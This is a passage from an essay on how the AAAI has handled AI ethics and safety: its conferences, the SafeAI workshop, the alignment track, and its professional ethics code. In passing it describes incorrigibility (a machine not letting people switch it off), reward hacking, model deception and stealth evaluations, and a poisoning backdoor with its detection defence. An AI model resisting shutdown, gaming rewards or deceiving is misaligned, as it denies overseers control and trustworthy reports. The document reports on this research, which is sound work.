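The two papers in the first row are Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" and "An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks" by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Carey studied whether a machine that is trying to learn what people want will let them switch it off. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal model of such a machine. In theory, the machine has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order is evidence about what people want. The word "incorrigibility" in the title refers to the failure of this reasoning.

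Titles are a crude guide, and another reader would sort some papers differently. One of the 2026 papers in the last row is about general-purpose AI "with systemic risks", a category in European law that can include loss of control. Those on alignment could be about present systems, future ones or both. "AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation", for example, applies to AI an idea from the law on trustees and doctors. But long-term risk was a small part of AIES from the beginning, and there is no sign that its share has grown. The larger change is in the third row. In 2018 many authors were still working on machine ethics, the subject of the AAAI's 2005 symposium. By 2026 most were studying how companies, employers and governments use existing AI.

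The organisers encouraged this. In their call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), they wrote that the effects of AI on society increasingly came from large-scale deployment and entrenched institutions, more than from technical choices alone. They especially wanted work "grounded in real-world AI deployments", which is hard to show in a paper on a system that nobody has built yet. "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight" was still one of about thirty topics, but "Human-level AI" was no longer listed.

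### SafeAI

The first AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI), a meeting for safety engineers and researchers on long-term risk, took place in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, at that year's main AAAI conference. The AAAI's Executive Council adopted the society's ethics code the next day.

Five volunteers organised it: Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Their call for papers proposed to "bridge short-term with long-term issues", and its eighteen topics do range widely. Some came from the established discipline of making aircraft and factories safe, such as certification and the monitoring of running systems. Others came from the literature on advanced AI:

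- corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off
- reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work people can't fully check
- the safety of AGI

The call also listed "avoiding negative side effects", the problem Weld and Etzioni had raised at the AAAI's main conference in 1994 with the example of a software agent that deletes files.

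SafeAI's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) shows the same mixture, with one session on automated driving and another on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety". A team from IBM Research won the prize for the best of the 22 papers presented, with one on detecting backdoors in neural networks. An attacker creates a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into the training data, so that the network works normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a sticker on a road sign. The IBM team's method sorts the training examples by the activity they produce inside the network. Doctored examples tend to form their own cluster, even though the network gives them the same label as genuine ones. The method is a practical defence for systems already in use, and also bears on the longer-term worry that a capable AI might behave well only until circumstances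 change.

The invited speakers mostly covered engineering. Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the US defence research agency, spoke on "Assured Autonomy", and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain spoke on systems that withstand inputs designed to fool them. Rossi gave the other keynote, "Ethically Bounded AI".

The AAAI's part was limited to giving the workshop a place at its conference and lending its name. The organisers published the papers through CEUR-WS, a free online service for workshop proceedings, rather than through the AAAI's press. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh worked, reported on the day and explained its purpose in *SafeAI Workshop* (2019). It wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give safety researchers somewhere to publish. So the AAAI chose to let people outside its leadership, some of them from an institute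 devoted to extreme risks, use its conference to reach its members.

SafeAI met again in New York on 7 February 2020. Its eight organisers included newcomers such as Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. In their opening slides, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that it would probably be possible to "harshly criticise any paper here today", because the participants came from such different disciplines and each would have missed something that mattered to the others. The series seems to have ended with its 2023 meeting.

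### Alignment at the main conference

By then the subject had begun to move into the main conference. In February 2023 the conference included a special track on safe and robust AI, and in 2024 it had one on safe, robust and responsible AI. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each had a special track on alignment. A special track has its own call for papers and reviewing criteria, but its papers go through the main conference's procedure and appear in the main proceedings. A main conference paper usually helps a researcher's career much more than a workshop paper does. The first of these tracks came two months before the presidents' letter, so the presidents were asking for more of something that had already started.

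In the AAAI's calls for 2025 and 2026, the organisers of the alignment track said they wanted to present alignment as a set of fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". They explained in the 2026 announcement, which the linguistics blog Language Log quoted in *Alignment*, that as people build more capable systems, it becomes "crucial" that the systems' goals and actions fit human values. The topics included how to model the preferences of a diverse population, how to test whether a model is safe, and how to give the people affected a say in which values it follows. The 2009 panel had asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave, but it had not suggested that this work should have the same standing as research on making them more capable.

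The track had 106 papers at the January 2026 conference in Singapore, according to a count of the list in *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) from dblp, a computer science bibliography. That is more than AIES accepted in any of its first three years, but still a small part of the conference. The AAAI's preface to the proceedings reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the main technical track, of which about 23,000 went through review, nearly twice as many as the year before.

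Judging by their titles, roughly ten of the 106 papers address problems that matter mainly because AI may outgrow human supervision. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues wrote about confirmation bias as an obstacle to scalable oversight. Another group studied "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, as people might one day have to train machines more capable than themselves. A third paper tested how well language models can deceive, and a fourth argued that regulators could probably catch developers who split up their computing to stay under a legal threshold.

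Far more of the papers were about getting today's models to follow preferences, refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick them. A few were only loosely connected with alignment, including one on diagnosing melanoma, one on grading the realism of three-dimensional shapes and one on how well models write Chinese essays. Authors choose the track themselves, and "alignment" is now used for many kinds of work. The conference has therefore attracted less research on controlling advanced AI than the number of papers suggests.

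### Does a separate venue bring a subject in or set it apart?

There was a good case for making AIES a separate conference, because few lawyers, philosophers and economists would otherwise have come to the AAAI. Reviewers at an ordinary AI conference look for new algorithms and experiments, so they would probably have rejected a paper on liability law or the moral status of machines. AIES could put a lawyer and a philosopher in charge of choosing such papers. It also let authors publish a one-page abstract and keep the full paper for a journal, because philosophers and economists build their careers on journal articles and many journals refuse work that has already been published.

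AI researchers could more easily ignore AIES once it was held separately from the main AAAI conference. According to a retrospective on the first AIES, the organisers held it just before the main conference to highlight the overlap between the two. A researcher who was presenting an algorithm in New Orleans could extend the trip by a few days and hear about discrimination law, whereas attending a meeting in Malmö in October requires a separate trip. A conference that recruits its own reviewers and writes its own call for papers also tends to drift towards the interests of the people who already attend. This is probably part of why AIES moved away from human-level AI just as the rest of the field was taking it more seriously.

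SafeAI and the alignment track suggest that a subject can also move the other way, from a workshop into the main conference, since many of the workshop's 2019 topics were in the main proceedings by 2026. The AAAI's main conference would very likely have accepted alignment research even if SafeAI had never met, because between those dates chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people, and making a model do as its users and developers intended became a commercial necessity. SafeAI's more plausible contribution was to give safety researchers a place at the conference when most of the field was not yet interested.

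The venues have also deepened the division that Conitzer and Russell regretted in the 2025 report, between people who work on present harms and people who worry about future catastrophe. The first group now meets mainly at AIES, and technical work on alignment goes to the main conference. Neither has much room for policy work on the most extreme risks. Some of that work has gone to the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a separate organisation whose proceedings, IASEAI (2026), are on the AAAI's publishing site. They include a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, an evaluation of whether leading models can act stealthily, and a paper by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller on how to unite research on AI safety and AI ethics.

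## What do the AAAI's ethics code and policy work commit it to?

The Executive Council adopted the AAAI Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct (the Code) on 28 January 2019, so the Code is better evidence of the society's own position on the ethics of AI than any panel's report.

### A code adapted from the ACM's

The Council had a draft in 2018. Its minutes, which AI Magazine's *AAAI News* (2018) printed that December, record a worry that the draft had "wide-reaching implications for several specialty areas of the law", such as privacy and intellectual property, and a suggestion that a specialist in nonprofit organisations should probably review it. The minutes call the document only a "Code of Conduct", which could also describe the separate conference rules that the AAAI approved on the same day as the Code. But those rules cover neither privacy nor intellectual property, so the worry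 was almost certainly about the Code.

The AAAI adapted the Code from the ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, as it explains in the preamble. The ACM's council had adopted the original on 22 June 2018. The AAAI's note on the Code's history lists the ACM's drafting team, led by Don Gotterbarn, but nobody from the AAAI. Most clauses differ from the ACM (2018) only in replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". The AAAI's first principle still describes all people as "stakeholders in computing".

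| Clause | Main duties | What the AAAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Avoid harm | Consider everyone a decision affects, undo or reduce unintended harm, report signs of risk | The name of the profession |
| 1.6 Respect privacy | Collect only the personal data a system needs, and let people know how it is used | Use of data must follow the applicable law; the ACM required "legitimate ends" and respect for people's rights |
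| 2.5 Evaluate systems and their risks | Assess systems thoroughly, with "extraordinary care" over machine learning | The name of the profession |
| 3.7 Take care of infrastructure | Look after systems on which society comes to depend | The name of the profession |
| 4.2 Treat violations as inconsistent with membership | Consider reporting breaches to the society | The AAAI's Council and bylaws replace the ACM's enforcement policy |

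The new privacy wording may have come from the legal review. It matters where privacy law is weak, because a member there could obey the law and still use data in a way the ACM's wording forbids. Both codes also require members to promote human rights and challenge unethical rules, which reduces the gap.

Clause 2.5 is the most important for AI safety, and the only one that mentions machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently while the system is in use, "or it should not be deployed". This is the AAAI's strictest rule about risky AI. The ACM, which has a much wider membership, wrote it for all of computing, and the AAAI added nothing to it.

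Clause 3.7 applies to systems that have become part of everyday activities such as commerce, healthcare and government. Leaders of the organisations that build these systems must provide fair access to them, monitor how much society relies on them, and ensure that someone develops standards of care where none exist. The Code counts anyone with influence in an organisation as a leader, so the clause could apply to a senior researcher as well as a chief executive.

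The AAAI had reasonable grounds for borrowing the ACM's code. The ACM had just finished a long revision with contributions from its international membership, and a researcher who belongs to both societies now has nearly the same duties in each. But the AAAI passed up the chance to say what is different about AI. By adopting the Code, the society accepted formal duties to the public, though we can infer little from that about what the Council thought of advanced AI.

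### What the Code requires in a hard case

Suppose a company asks an AAAI member to release an AI agent that can send emails and make payments. The agent did well in tests, but nobody can predict how it will behave outside them.

The member must first evaluate the agent thoroughly and objectively, and report to the "appropriate parties" any issue that might lead to major risk (clause 2.5). Clause 1.3 requires full disclosure of a system's limitations, so the member can't present good test results as proof that the agent is safe. The company must then either withhold the agent or release it and reassess the risks frequently, and clause 2.9 calls for monitoring and patches after release.

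If the managers ignore the warning, the member may need to "blow the whistle" under clause 1.2. Clause 1.7 allows the member to disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law or the Code, but only to appropriate authorities. Under clause 2.6, the member's own ethical judgement is the final guide to whether to work on the project.

The Code does not define "frequent" or "reliably predicted", identify the appropriate parties, or set a level of risk that no benefit could justify. It also states that misguided reports of risk can do harm. According to the preamble, the Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Conscientious members could cite clause 2.5 to defend either releasing the agent and reviewing it every week or refusing to release it.

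Letting members choose between reassessing a system and withholding it is also a weakness. Reassessment works when the first failures are small and reversible. If an agent pays a bill twice, the company can recover the money and fix the fault. Reassessment is little help when a system's first serious failure is a disaster, which is the kind of failure that people who worry about long-term risk have in mind. A strict reader could reply that clause 1.2 requires members to minimise all harm, so they must withhold such a system. The ACM's original code was certainly meant to stop some releases. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reported that it urged companies not to market products whose ill effects they could not reduce. But members have to work out for themselves when the Code requires them to withhold a system.

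Clause 2.5 is also about deployment, so a laboratory that trains a dangerous system and keeps it for internal use would instead fall under the more general duties to avoid harm and assess risks. The presidents' letter of 2023 had a similar gap, since it asked governments to regulate applications.

The Code does not mention loss of control, AGI, superintelligence or autonomous weapons. Its general duties can still apply to them, and clause 1.2 requires careful analysis of the "emergent properties of systems", which could include an AI's unexpected pursuit of its own survival. Members who fear losing control of AI could appeal to these clauses, but members can accept the Code even if they consider that fear absurd.

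### Enforcement

Members who notice a breach "should consider" reporting it, and the Council or a committee it appoints "may" review the report, so the AAAI has not promised to investigate. The AAAI's bylaws require a vote of two thirds of the whole Council to suspend or expel a member, who must first receive written notice with reasons, and a hearing. A simple majority can later reinstate someone who applies in writing.

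The ACM's enforcement procedures in 2022 were far more detailed than the AAAI's. A complainant normally had 180 days to file a complaint. If the chair of the ethics committee took it up, a preliminary inquiry followed. If the case went to a hearing, the ACM's council had to decide whether a violation was "more likely than not", and any finding or penalty needed the votes of three quarters of all its members. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and the accused could appeal to the president. The AAAI's Code and bylaws contain no deadline for complaints, standard of proof or right of appeal.

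No case of the AAAI disciplining a member under the Code appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none exists, because professional societies usually keep such findings confidential. When the ACM considered publishing more about violations of its policies, an article in Communications of the ACM described the proposal as going beyond standard practice at other societies. However, confidential penalties do little to show other members what the Code prohibits.

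The Code reaches more people through publishing. For its conference in Montréal in February 2027, the AAAI requires all authors, including non-members, and all reviewers to honour its "Code of Professional Conduct", apparently meaning the Code, and warns that it may reject a paper if an author has violated it. For a researcher who needs publications, rejection may be a more serious threat than expulsion from a society. Neither penalty affects a company that releases a reckless product but submits no papers.

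### Rules for events and publications

The AAAI has two other sets of rules that are easy to confuse with the Code. One of them, the *Code of Conduct for Conferences and Events* (2019), is about how people treat each other at meetings and has no rules about the AI systems that participants build. It prohibits harassment, intimidation and sustained disruption, and applies to sponsors as well as participants. AAAI representatives can remove offenders immediately or call the police, and a subcommittee of the Council reviews complaints.

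The AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) covers plagiarism, authorship, conflicts of interest and the confidentiality of peer review. The society's Publications Committee created and approved it. The June 2024 version included a paragraph on plagiarism "whether the result of the use of an LLM [large language model] or otherwise", with penalties that included barring authors from meetings and informing their employers. The July version dropped that paragraph and added a ban on sharing data from submissions and reviews. In its separate publication policies, the AAAI refuses to accept AI systems as authors, because they can't be accountable for a paper, and forbids reviewers to use AI tools to generate review content. These rules concern honest scholarship, and a paper describing a dangerous system could comply with all of them.

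The Code shares a web page with a short statement on inclusion. In April 2024 the statement was headed "AAAI Diversity Statement" and dated 19 June 2021. By June 2026 the AAAI had renamed it the "AAAI Plurality Statement", removed the date, and titled the whole page "AAAI Ethics and Plurality". The statement's wording stayed the same, including its commitment to an inclusive community without regard to race, gender identity or disability. The page title probably changed after June 2024, when the AAAI's conference rules still linked to the page as "AAAI Ethics and Diversity". The AAAI gives no reason for the change on the page.

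### The research roadmap of 2019

Seven months after adopting the Code, the AAAI endorsed a long list of requests for AI research in the United States. It sponsored the project with the Computing Community Consortium, a part of the Computing Research Association (CRA) that helps American computer scientists set research priorities. The AAAI's president, Yolanda Gil, and president-elect, Bart Selman, led the work. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019), the project took a year and involved more than 100 researchers, and the organisers asked for comments on a draft in May 2019. Thomas Dietterich and Daniel Weld, who had both written about making AI safe, were among its workshop chairs.

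The Computing Community Consortium's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) sets three research priorities in its executive summary: combining separate AI abilities into one system, better interaction between people and machines, and "self-aware learning". Self-aware learning includes learning methods that are robust and can measure their own uncertainty, which was also a theme of Dietterich's presidential address. The interaction priority includes behaviour that users can correct directly. Both would help with safety, although the summary presents them mainly as ways to make AI more useful.

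Gil, Selman and their colleagues mainly asked for money. They wanted ten years of funding for national research centres, each supporting about 100 faculty members, 200 engineers and 500 students. They also wanted laboratories in places such as hospitals and schools, where researchers could work with data they would not otherwise get.

The roadmap's summary mentions "AI safety engineering" once, as an example of an interdisciplinary subject to encourage, in one of seven recommendations on training the AI workforce. Another recommendation calls for ethics to be central to how people design and operate AI systems. The summary raises concerns about security, ethical use and the future of work, but doesn't mention loss of control. This omission proves little because the roadmap, like the policy reports of 1994 and 1995, was a request for funding. The roadmap gives ethics more prominence than the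 report to ARPA did, and this time the society's leaders asked for safety work by name.

Selman went a little further when he presented the roadmap. When an audience member asked how to prevent the misuse of AI, he said that society must work to align AI systems with human values, and that government grants should continue to address ethics and long-term impacts (Computing Community Consortium, 2020). This was a remark in a discussion and not AAAI policy.

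### Committees and formal positions in 2026

In late November 2026, Stephen Smith was the AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi was past president, Michael Wooldridge was president-elect and David E. Smith was secretary-treasurer. Susan Epstein of Hunter College chaired the ethics committee. Laura Hiatt of the US Naval Research Laboratory was responsible for "US Initiatives and Policy" together with Selman, who was also the society's liaison with the CRA. The four councillors serving until 2029 included Virginia Dignum of Umeå University in Sweden, who is known for her work on responsible AI.

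The AAAI has appointed people to work on ethics and policy, but its list of officers does not describe what the two committees do. The bylaws do not establish either as a standing committee, so they can act in the society's name only as the Council or the president has authorised. The policy post also covers only the United States, although the society has members worldwide and the president-elect works in Britain.

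The Code and the roadmap's summary take no position on AI regulation, autonomous weapons or advanced AI. The "Past Policy Reports" menu on the AAAI's website did not contain one either. In 2026 it listed only the reports of 1994 and 1995, and did not include the roadmap. The menu is not a complete record, however, and might omit a letter or statement that the AAAI co-signed with the CRA.
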